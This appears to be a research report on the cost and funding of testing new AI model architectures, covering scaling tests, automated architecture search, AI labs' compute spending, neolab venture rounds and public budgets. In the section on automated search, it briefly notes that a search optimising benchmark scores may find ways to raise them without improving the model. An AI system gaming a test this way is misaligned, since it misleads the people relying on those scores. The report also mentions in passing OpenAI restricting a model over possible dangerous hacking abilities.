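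The prediction error was also an incomplete guide to the large model's performance. After pretraining, the hybrid was ahead of Olmo 3 in mathematics and exam questions but behind in code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). It overtook Olmo 3 in both during a later stage of training, but the two models' data and settings differed somewhat in that stage. The hybrid also scored 85.0 on a test with 64,000-token texts, against 70.9 for Olmo 3. With Olmo 3's method of extending the text length, the hybrid scored 76.9, so more than half of the gain came from something other than the new layers.

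The largest losses came after post-training. The hybrid kept its lead on MMLU but scored 57.3 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, against 69.3 for Olmo 3. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 10.2 against Olmo 3's 20.4. The losses may not be permanent, because the team had reused a post-training recipe developed for the transformer and the results were sensitive to the software that generated the answers. But a company that judged the design by its pretraining results would have missed these losses.

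### Automated search makes testing the bottleneck

AI systems can now propose and program new designs, so new ideas take less work to produce. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, which two AI agents ran in 27 days. The agents found a combination of existing components that no human had proposed. After 50 experiments, their search had reached a score of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

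A large number of candidate architectures can still lack variety. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the architectures language models propose often follow a narrow set of patterns from their training data. The researchers use a separate algorithm to steer the search towards different designs and leave only the remaining details to the language model.

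*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes testing each proposed design as one of the main obstacles for an automated system, because the only way to measure a design's quality is to train it from scratch and run benchmarks. A search that optimises benchmark scores may also find ways to raise them without improving the model.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovered, Not Designed*, tested whether small experiments help with this problem. At Meta, they gave two automated searches the same total GPU compute to improve a language model with 185 million parameters. One search tried every proposal on the full training text. The other tried proposals on 2% or 5% of the text, tested the promising ones on other samples and then on about 10%, and used the full text only for those that passed.

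The direct search completed 70 full runs, and none raised accuracy by the required 1% in relative terms. The staged search completed 39 full runs, and 13 met that threshold. Its best result raised average accuracy from about 40.3% to 41.3%. Small tests thus produced many more successes from the budget, although two-thirds of the proposals that passed them still failed in the full run.

The experiment provides less evidence about new architectures, because only one of the successful changes, to the way the model marks token order, altered the architecture. The others involved the optimiser and averaging several saved copies of the model. The model also stayed the same size throughout, so the result shows that gains carried over to more text, but not whether they would carry over to larger models. In a separate search for recommendation systems, one design gained 10.66% on another small dataset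 and then lost 0.79% at larger scale.

Testing many designs can also make the best one look better than it is. If a team tests 100 variants that are all equally good, the best will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Peng and colleagues saw something similar when they searched for better reinforcement-learning methods. Their best method gained 6.64% in the larger test used to select it. On 632 other programming tasks, the best candidate solved 23.10%, slightly less than the unmodified method's 23.26%.

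Projects still need a computing budget when ideas become cheaper to produce, because they have more candidates to test. Good small tests become more valuable, and projects need to set aside money to confirm the results of the candidates that do best.

### When to pay for the next step

Some ideas never need a large training run. If a new kernel produces the same output as the old one, a short check and a timing test on the intended hardware are enough. No standard thresholds exist for a new architecture, but the cases above support the following steps. The costs use the late-November price and cover both the new design and one transformer.

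| Step | Approximate computing cost | Pay for the next step if |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters, three runs of each design | $1,100 | The new design's lead is larger than the differences between repeat runs, or it can do something useful that the transformer cannot |
| Scaling study, 60 million to 1 billion parameters | $12,000–18,000 | Its lead holds or grows over the three largest sizes, and the smaller runs predict the largest with an error well below that lead |
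| 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | $1.4 million, or $0.7 million if a comparable transformer already exists | It matches the forecast and keeps up at the planned text length and in reasoning after post-training |
| Test at the planned commercial size | Depends on the product | It keeps its lead on the company's own data and runs faster or more cheaply in practice |

A design that is slightly behind in the first step may still deserve a scaling study if there is a specific reason to expect it to improve faster with scale. The funder should stop if the gap has not narrowed by the largest size tested. Even if the study only prevents mistakes, its $18,000 cost is justified if it lowers the chance of wasting a $0.7 million run by about three percentage points. The funder can release the money for the third step in parts, since the first trillion tokens cost only about $120,000 per model.

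Several signs suggest that a small result is misleading:

- The order of the designs changes from one size to the next, as it did for the Mamba2 hybrid.
- The designs tie on short texts, and nobody has tested the lengths that users will need.
- The new design had more tuning, newer data or a different later training stage than the transformer. Sun warns that a change in the data alone can reverse a result.
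- The reported design is the best of many variants, and the team has not tested it again on fresh tasks.
- The evidence comes from converting a trained transformer, while the plan is to train from scratch, or the reverse.
- The team reports a saving in FLOP but no measured training or serving time.

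## What the large AI companies spend on research computing

Only a few companies can afford to test a new architecture at the size of a commercial model, and none publishes a budget for it. Outsiders have to start with a company's total computing bill and subtract the cost of serving users, which leaves its spending on R&D compute. Subtracting the cost of final training runs leaves a smaller amount that includes architecture research.

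### Estimating the cost of final runs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI companies and their computing, first made this calculation for OpenAI's 2024 spending. Press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors put training at $3 billion, serving at $1.8 billion and research computing at $1 billion. The last figure was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles research computing to $2 billion and brings R&D compute (training plus research computing) to $5 billion. With three years, the total would be $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures include a projection for the last quarter.

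Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. GPT-4.5 probably cost the most. Epoch had better evidence about the computers used to train it, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, than about the number of operations. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Multiplying the lowest and then the highest values gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but even $1.2 billion would be only about a quarter of the $5 billion.

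Denain and Wu later applied the method to two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute. Since companies pay for computing months before they release a model, Denain and Wu counted the models released in a period that starts and ends one quarter later than the spending.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
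|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea and Z.ai's doesn't, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. But MiniMax and Z.ai both spent far more on other R&D computing than on final runs, so a newcomer with public money may not be able to skip the experiments by reading other people's papers.

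### How far the shares could be off

The share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final training runs depends heavily on the uncertain cost of its video model Hailuo 02. Leaving out the final runs of the Hailuo models gives a share of 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this is too low because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, the top of its estimated range, it would add 36 percentage points and bring final runs to nearly half of the total. The finding that final runs take a minority of the money is therefore more certain for OpenAI than for MiniMax.

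The choice of dates also matters when spending grows quickly. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025. That leaves about $33 million of the twelve-month total for the second half of 2024, so moving the period by six months would change the total greatly. For MiniMax, the same breakdown gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million Denain and Wu give for a full year that includes those months, so one of the two figures or periods is probably wrong. If MiniMax's twelve-month total was higher than $141 million, final runs took less than 22.6% of it.

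Z.ai's total covers only the fees it paid to outside computing services. It leaves out the cost of equipment the company owns or leases, which makes the share spent on final runs look larger than it was.

These shares measure spending. The shares of operations performed are different, because chips are busier in final runs than in experiments, so each dollar buys more operations. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30% utilisation and its other R&D work 15%, final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 18% of the operations. A regulator who wants to limit training compute needs the share of operations rather than the share of spending that a funder would use to draw up a budget.

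### Why experiments are not the same as basic research

The other 77% to 90% includes scaling studies for the next product, the generation of synthetic training data, and models that a company trained and then decided not to release, so it can't be treated as a budget for basic research. By the OECD's definitions, a team that runs dozens of tests to choose the data for a planned model is doing experimental development.

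Companies use their own terms for this work. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, says that "long-term, foundational research" takes most of the company's compute and investment, and refers to hundreds of projects started by staff. A critic in the same article says that original "blue-sky" research is hard to do there. Both could be right, because long-term research can still serve the company's goal, which Chen describes as an automated researcher. Chen gives no figure for work on architectures, and outsiders cannot check his statement.

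### Which accounts separate research from serving

The Hong Kong prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai list spending on computing for R&D separately from spending on computing for users. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the closest figures come from press reports. Epoch AI took Anthropic's 2025 figures from The Information's reporting and calls its own estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving | R&D share of the two | Basis |
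|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Press reports and an assumption |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Prospectus |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Prospectus |

The share is lowest at Anthropic and highest at Z.ai, which had little revenue and few paying users to serve. A company's computing bill can grow rapidly as it gains customers, even if it does no more research, so its total is a poor guide to research spending at the companies whose sales are growing fastest.

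Anthropic's public prospectus of 26 October 2026 reports $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Lorica notes in *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) that these figures include both training new models and serving customers. They do not show how much went to each.

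An amended filing in November added third-quarter figures. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the annual rate at close to $40 billion and says the spending is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling. In 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million.

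The combined figure gives only a rough idea of research spending, because the share that went to serving is unknown. If serving had still cost 60% of revenue, as press reports suggest for 2025, it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter, more than the entire computing bill. Serving must therefore have become cheaper relative to sales. At 40% of revenue, it would have cost $6.8 billion and left $3.1 billion for research and training. At 30%, it would have left $4.8 billion. Either amount is large for a single quarter, given that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in all of 2024, but the difference between them comes entirely from a guess about serving costs.

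The ratio of computing costs to revenue doesn't resolve this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio could have fallen because serving models became cheaper or because research spending grew more slowly than sales. It rose to 58 cents in the third quarter. Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, so part of the increase in spending reflects higher prices.

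Some reports also quote a much larger number for Anthropic, its total purchase commitments and leases. Sacra puts these at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The contracts are for future capacity, much of it for the years after 2030, which Anthropic may use for research or for customers. Public shareholders are about to bear part of the cost. At the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares that the company itself is selling would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, and it has named infrastructure as one possible use of the money.

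### OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI's accounts separate R&D from the cost of revenue, which includes serving its models. Where's Your Ed At published figures from leaked, audited accounts that the Financial Times verified, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, as TechSpot also reports. Its cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion over the same period.

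OpenAI's R&D expense includes salaries, so it is an upper limit on the company's spending on R&D computing. Epoch's estimate of $5 billion for 2024 is consistent with this limit, at just under two-thirds of that year's R&D expense. In 2025, $10.59 billion of the R&D expense went to Microsoft. If nearly all of that paid for computing, OpenAI's spending on R&D computing at least doubled in a year. The 2025 figure could be higher, because OpenAI may also have rented computing from other companies.

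Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for research and serving in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The 2025 budget would then have been about $17 billion, and the payments to Microsoft for R&D would have made up a little over 60% of it. The same share in 2026 would mean about $30 billion for R&D compute. This estimate rests on several uncertain steps, and serving may well take a larger share now.

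Company-wide accounts are even less useful for Google and Meta. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $49.3 billion of R&D in 2024 and Meta reported $43.9 billion, but those totals include work on advertising systems, phones, headsets and much else. A reader would therefore learn almost nothing about AI research by comparing them with OpenAI's $7.81 billion.

An estimate of how many chips each laboratory has is more informative. Analysts express this in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million, based on the electrical power OpenAI disclosed for its data centres. Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million. The range is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Meta's figure is uncertain for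 the same reason, though Epoch thinks that its AI laboratory probably didn't have the most computing power in 2025. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, was probably fifth.

These estimates are for 2025 and are already dated. SpaceX has since expanded its data centres, and Epoch now lists the company's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre in the world.

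### How computing limits researchers at OpenAI

Even a company with more than a million chips has to ration them. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI set computing budgets at quarterly meetings and let teams request extra "flex" capacity in between. OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Fortune's unnamed sources said that the team never received close to that amount and that executives routinely refused its extra requests. The account is two years old and concerns safety research, but a team with an unproven architecture would compete for chips in the same way, probably without a public promise of computing.

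OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes research as a sequence in which people design improvements, write tests for them, build the software to try them at scale, and fit the successful ones into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI calls compute another "gating factor" and expects it may become more important as AI agents remove other delays.

The agents already do much of the programming. By mid-August 2026, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day worked by a human in the research organisation. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its supply of computing also grew over that period, so the agents may not account for all of the increase. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would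 have taken a human four to eight hours.

Agents also add to OpenAI's computing costs. At the prices it charges customers, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 per researcher, although OpenAI's own cost is lower if it makes a profit on sales. A cost estimate based only on training runs omits this expense, and a university group that wants to work the same way has to pay the list price.

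In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because early evidence suggested it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. With so much work waiting, an architecture experiment at such a company displaces another project, in addition to what it costs in electricity and rent.

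### What large companies have built beyond the plain transformer

No company publishes the share of its R&D compute that it gives to new architectures, and the share can't be estimated from the accounts above. Even a very small share would pay for a lot of research. One percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 was $50 million, enough for about a hundred runs of the 7-billion-parameter example at $2 an hour. With 1.7 million H100-equivalents running at once, OpenAI could in principle have finished one of those runs in about eight minutes.

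The models that companies release are firmer evidence than their budgets. Several companies have trained large hybrids and published enough detail to estimate the training cost roughly with the cost formula. The table assumes 30% utilisation and the late-November price of $2.95 an hour.

| Model | Design | Parameters used per token, and training tokens | Approximate cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
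| Griffin (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Recurrent layers, with attention to a window of recent tokens | 14 billion, 300 billion | $70,000 |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI, 2025) | Three recurrent layers for each layer of full attention | 3 billion, 5.7 trillion | $0.3 million |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba, 2025) | Three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention | 3 billion, 15 trillion | $0.7 million |
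| Nemotron-H 56B (NVIDIA, 2025) | Mostly Mamba-2 layers, with ten attention layers | 56 billion, 20 trillion | $19 million |

The figures for Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next are probably too low, because mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less fully. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-H largely with 8-bit numbers, which should have made it cheaper than the table shows. If final runs took the same share of these projects as they did of R&D compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the full projects cost four to ten times as much as the final runs. For Kimi Linear that would be roughly $1 million to $3 million, which a large public grant could cover.

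Two companies later built much larger models based on these designs. Alibaba kept the Gated DeltaNet hybrid in Qwen 3.5, whose first model, released in February 2026, has 397 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI developed Kimi Linear's recurrent layer further for Kimi K3. Large companies are therefore willing to put some new layers into their main products. But all of the models in the table keep some form of attention and generate text one token at a time. Google has gone further in research, with Titans, a design whose memory module keeps learning while the model processes text, and Gemini Diffusion, an experimental text diffusion model demonstrated in 2025.

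Much less is public about the leading closed models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture and size. Google has described Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer without giving the details of its layers. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and NVIDIA release the parameters of many of their models, so anyone can see which layers those models use.

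This difference makes it hard to say who takes more risks with architecture. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that companies with less computing power may gamble on unusual designs to use less of it, while the leaders lose more if a very large run fails. The list of published hybrids fits that suggestion, but it would look the same if the leaders were testing just as many designs and not publishing the results. The same article points out that Google and OpenAI, which both have abundant computing power, produced the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

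## What venture investors put into research-first laboratories

Well-known researchers can now raise enough money to test their ideas outside the large companies. The pattern began in June 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence. According to Radical Ventures, the company raised $1 billion within four months. Less than a year later investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had published no roadmap. Since the start of 2025, 13 model developers in North America and Europe, not counting the leading laboratories, have raised at least $1 billion in a single round. Radical classes eight of them as neolabs.

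A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors paid for their share. Only the amount raised is money the company can spend on research.

| Laboratory and date | Raised | Valuation | Technical bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | $1 billion | $32 billion within a year | Not published |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Not published at the time |
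| Humans&, January 2026 | $480 million | $4.5 billion | Models that collaborate with people |
| Flapping Airplanes, January 2026 | $180 million | about $1.5 billion | Learning from less data |
| Adaption Labs, February 2026 | $50 million | Not disclosed | Models that keep learning after training |
| AMI Labs, March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the new money | World models |
| Ineffable Intelligence, April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Reinforcement learning |
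| Mirendil, June 2026 | $200 million | about $1 billion | Agents that do AI research |
| Flapping Airplanes, October 2026 | $1 billion | $6 billion | Learning from less data |
| Noeri, November 2026 | $110 million | Not disclosed | Adapting existing models to a company's tasks |
| Mirendil, November 2026 | $1 billion | Not disclosed | Agents that do AI research |
| Discovery Loop, December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | Automated research and engineering |

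### Which rounds pay for new architectures

AMI Labs has one of the clearest plans to replace the language model. Its founder, Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, wants models to learn by predicting abstract features of sensor data (Griffin, 2026, *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises Record $1.03 Billion*). He calls this a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, but the name refers mainly to what the model predicts, and its parts can be ordinary transformers.

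Flapping Airplanes is harder to classify. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its founders want to train models with less data and computing power. Radical lists the company under energy-based models. The company is also rewriting the software that runs NVIDIA's chips, which could speed up existing designs as well as new ones.

Two other laboratories are working on how models learn. Ineffable Intelligence is the London company of David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. It wants to build a system that gains knowledge by acting in an environment, according to PYMNTS's *From Plumbers to Moonshots, AI Investors Left Nothing Unfunded*. Adaption Labs wants to build models that learn continuously without expensive retraining, Fortune (2026) reports. Both might need new architectures, but they could also apply their methods to a transformer.

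Mirendil mostly uses existing models. Its platform runs models from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside open-source models and its own, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). The company has also trained a model from scratch, but it emphasised that one researcher did the work with agents, which wrote more than 99% of the code. Noeri changes the instructions, tools and models that a business already uses, according to *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026).

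Discovery Loop, the company of Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, is harder to classify. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on the company's models and infrastructure. These loops could find a new architecture, but investors funded the search system and the people who build it, so the round belongs under automation until the company describes a new design.

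The remaining companies have published too little to classify. *Announcing our investment in humans&* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites the founders' research record and their different vision for AI, but contains little information about the model's layers.

The twelve rounds add up to about $9.4 billion. About $3.4 billion went to laboratories that have described a new way for models to learn, $2.5 billion to those that automate research or adapt existing models, and $3.5 billion to those with no clear technical plan. Only AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes, which raised $2.2 billion between them, appear to be planning a different design for the model itself. That is less than a quarter of the total, and some of it will pay for data, software and ordinary training.

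### What investors' own totals count

The published totals are much larger, and most come from firms that profit when neolabs attract attention. Radical Ventures co-led Discovery Loop's round. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, compiled the broadest count, which appeared in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). NEA, a venture firm that has backed World Labs and Sakana AI, published another in *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026). Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* lists twelve companies that had no generally available product.

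| Compiled by | What the figure covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Radical Ventures | More than 40 neolabs over three years | $40 billion raised |
| Radical Ventures | Only neolabs pursuing general intelligence | $15 billion raised |
| Leonis Capital | 119 laboratories since 2024, including robotics and drug discovery | $94.3 billion raised |
| Etzioni | Twelve companies without a product | about $30 billion raised |
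| NEA | AI research laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.68 trillion in valuations |

One company, Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus, has raised $16.2 billion, more than half of Etzioni's total. General-purpose developers make up 93.6% of the value in NEA's figure, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence account for nearly all of that share.

None of these compilers reports funding by architecture. Radical's $15 billion is the closest figure, but it includes world models and other approaches that may still use the transformer. A funder who wants to know how much private money supports a particular design has to check each company individually.

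### How the money reaches a laboratory

Biotechnology investors often promise a large sum and release it in instalments, each after a specified scientific result. Etzioni argues that the new AI laboratories have the same long timelines and high risk of failure as biotechnology companies but receive their money in one large round. One reason, according to Leonis, is that a drug company has clinical trials and a regulator to mark its progress, while AI laboratories choose their own tests and keep many of the results private.

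Some AI start-ups accept investment in instalments. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* describes a $300 million round in three parts for Gimlet Labs, which works on serving models rather than on new architectures. Splitting a round does not necessarily tie the money to results, since the parts may come from different investors or at different prices.

Successive funding rounds can partly tie money to results. Flapping Airplanes received $180 million and then, nine months later, $1 billion. Mirendil raised its $1 billion a month after publishing its training result. An investor who wanted firmer conditions for an architecture project could release the money in stages tied to tests, starting with a scaling study.

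Investors don't always get much control for their money. Thinking Machines gave its founder, Mira Murati, a board vote worth one more than all the other votes combined, according to Future Nexus' *All Insights*.

Part of the money also returns to the investors as payment for computing. Google invested in Ineffable Intelligence and then became its cloud supplier, using NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). NVIDIA had invested in the same round. Google is also both an investor in Mirendil and a cloud supplier to it.

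If an investor contributes computing instead of cash, the value of the contribution depends on the price per hour. A $100 million credit buys about 17 million H100-hours at the October price of a prepaid block on Amazon's cloud, or about 34 million at the late-November market price. The companies in the table have not published how much of their funding is cash and how much is computing, so their headline amounts may include some computing at list prices.

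NVIDIA has invested in nine of Etzioni's twelve companies and holds shares in 34 of the 119 laboratories in the Leonis data published by 新浪科技. A chip maker can earn money from a laboratory's purchases even if the research fails. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence that an idea is promising than the same amount from an investor who gains only if the company succeeds.

### The British state's stake in Ineffable Intelligence

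Two public investors joined Ineffable's round. The British Business Bank, a development bank owned by the UK government, put in $20 million, or 1.8% of the total. The government's Sovereign AI Fund did not disclose how much it invested, but it typically invests £1 million to £10 million, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. If it stayed within that range, the two together supplied at most about 3% of the round.

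*Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the fund invests on commercial terms beside private investors, so taxpayers share in any profit. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND gives grants to new laboratories instead. The British investors announced no requirement that Ineffable publish its research. Private investors supplied nearly all the money, so the public stake probably did more to give Britain an interest in the company than to make the research possible.

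Public computing could make more difference to smaller companies. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and offers up to 1 million GPU-hours. Those hours would cost about $3 million at the late-November H100 price, and they would be enough for four runs of the 7-billion-parameter example. When the government announced the Ineffable investment, it was also giving six other start-ups time on its supercomputers. In return, some of them gave the fund the first chance to invest when they next raise money (a right of first refusal).

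### What $1 billion buys in a year

A laboratory's annual budget depends on how long its funding round has to last. Joshi and colleagues expect investors in neolabs to wait five to seven years for a commercial signal, but a company can spend faster if it expects to raise more.

These laboratories have small staffs. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Flapping Airplanes had a couple of dozen people when it raised $1 billion. Discovery Loop has 43. The table assumes 40 people at an average cash cost of $2 million a year each, with the rest of the money spent on H100s at $2.95 an hour.

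| Round lasts | Pay per year | Computing per year | H100s running all year | 7-billion-parameter runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $80 million | $920 million | 35,600 | 1,300 |
| Two years | $80 million | $420 million | 16,300 | 600 |
| Five years | $80 million | $120 million | 4,600 | 170 |

Computing takes 60% to 92% of the money, which fits Radical's estimate of "well over half" of a neolab's spending. Spending on offices, data and failed jobs would reduce the number of useful runs.

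Pay is the least certain figure. According to Leonis, a start-up hiring senior researchers may have to compete with offers of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It can pay largely in shares, which is one reason founders want a high valuation. If the average cash cost were $5 million, the two-year laboratory could rent 11,600 chips, and the five-year one would have no money left for computing.

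The two-year budget is ample for testing architectures at moderate size, but OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about a hundred times as many as this budget would provide. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $280 million, two-thirds of the laboratory's computing budget for the year.

The earlier steps need much less money. A laboratory that spent $50 million over two years and employed 15 people at $500,000 a year each would have $17.5 million a year left for computing, enough for 25 runs of the 7-billion-parameter example. Mirendil reports spending less than $10 million on computing for its first model, including small experiments, agents, data processing and the final run.

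These amounts will pay for more research if computing gets cheaper. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* relays a December report by The Information that chip rental rates are falling. A 20% drop would give a laboratory 25% more chip hours for the same money.

### How long investors are likely to keep paying

Most of these companies have little income. Only 16 of the 119 laboratories in the Leonis data had disclosed any revenue. AMI Labs planned to spend its first year entirely on research. Discovery Loop has begun sharing results with a few companies, although HedgeCo Insights' *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) describes its commercial plans as undefined. Flapping Airplanes intends to sell its technology eventually.

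High valuations add to the pressure. Etzioni calculates that if investors want ten times their money and only one of the twelve companies succeeds, that company must be worth about $1.3 trillion. Leonis compares two hypothetical laboratories that each end up worth $100 billion. Investors who enter one at a $32 billion valuation, with $15 billion still to raise, earn about 2.5 times their money, while those who enter the other at $1 billion, with $300 million still to raise, earn about 87 times. Cheap tests of an architecture suit this kind of investor much better than a plan that requires a frontier-scale run before the laboratory has anything to sell.

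Earlier research start-ups had mixed fates:

- OpenAI explored several directions for a few years before it committed itself to scaling up the transformer. It became a commercial success by narrowing its research.
- Inflection AI raised $1.5 billion. In 2024 Microsoft hired its team and licensed its technology, which left little of the original company.
- Adept and Character, two other AI start-ups, could not continue in their original independent form, but Leonis argues that their teams kept their value to larger companies.
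- Prior Labs, which builds models for data in tables, found a buyer in the software company SAP in May 2026. SAP committed more than €1 billion.

An acquisition can repay investors and keep a team employed but still end the project they funded. A buyer wants technology that fits its own products, so an unusual architecture may survive only if it already works well enough to use in them. Radical also warns that the number of likely buyers is shrinking, and that some deals to hire a team leave little for shareholders.

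A laboratory can lose its researchers without being sold. *AI Is Going Back to the Lab* describes prominent researchers leaving new laboratories for large technology companies, which worried investors. People also move the other way. Four of Ineffable's six senior hires had worked with Silver at Google DeepMind, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). When a company's valuation depends heavily on a few people, one departure can make the next funding round harder to raise.

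Investors can also become less willing to fund a laboratory before its research produces an answer. In late 2025 Thinking Machines sought a valuation of $50 billion, about four times its previous one, and did not complete the round. In January 2026 The Lowdown Blog (2026) described researchers who expected the chance to raise large sums quickly to pass. That chance still existed in December, when Discovery Loop had more offers than it accepted. But a laboratory that raised $1 billion in late 2026 and spends it over two years will need to raise more by late 2028, whether or not its architecture is ready for a large test.

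## What governments spend, and how much of it reaches AI architectures

Governments usually publish totals for AI spending as a whole, not for architecture research. These totals can include school programmes, supercomputers for climate science and robotic chemistry laboratories, so finding the part that could pay for architecture research requires breaking each one down. The US National Science Foundation counts nearly $1 billion a year as AI spending, but probably no more than about 5% of it is available for research on new architectures.

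### How to read a public AI budget

A headline figure becomes useful once a reader has answered these questions about it:

- **Is the research about AI itself?** A grant to search for new drugs with an existing transformer is chemistry, and it doesn't test a new architecture.
- **What does the money buy?** A supercomputer can't pay a researcher's salary, and an ordinary grant can't supply the 236,000 GPU-hours of the 7-billion-parameter example.
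- **How many years does it cover?** Governments like to announce the total for a whole programme, while companies report what they spent in a year or a quarter.
- **Is it new?** Some announcements repeat earlier promises or give existing programmes an AI label.
- **Has anyone received it?** In the United States, the president's request is a proposal, an appropriation lets an agency spend, and an award commits money to one project. The words "up to" give only a ceiling.

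Canada's 2025 budget promised C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing, or about C$185 million a year. But C$800 million of that came from funds the government had already set aside, so the new money was about C$25 million a year. The funding will pay for infrastructure, and researchers will still need grants to hire people who can use it.

### The National Science Foundation's AI spending

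The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the academic computer science in the United States. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the administration asked Congress to give the NSF $3.9 billion. Congress gave it $8.75 billion, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026).

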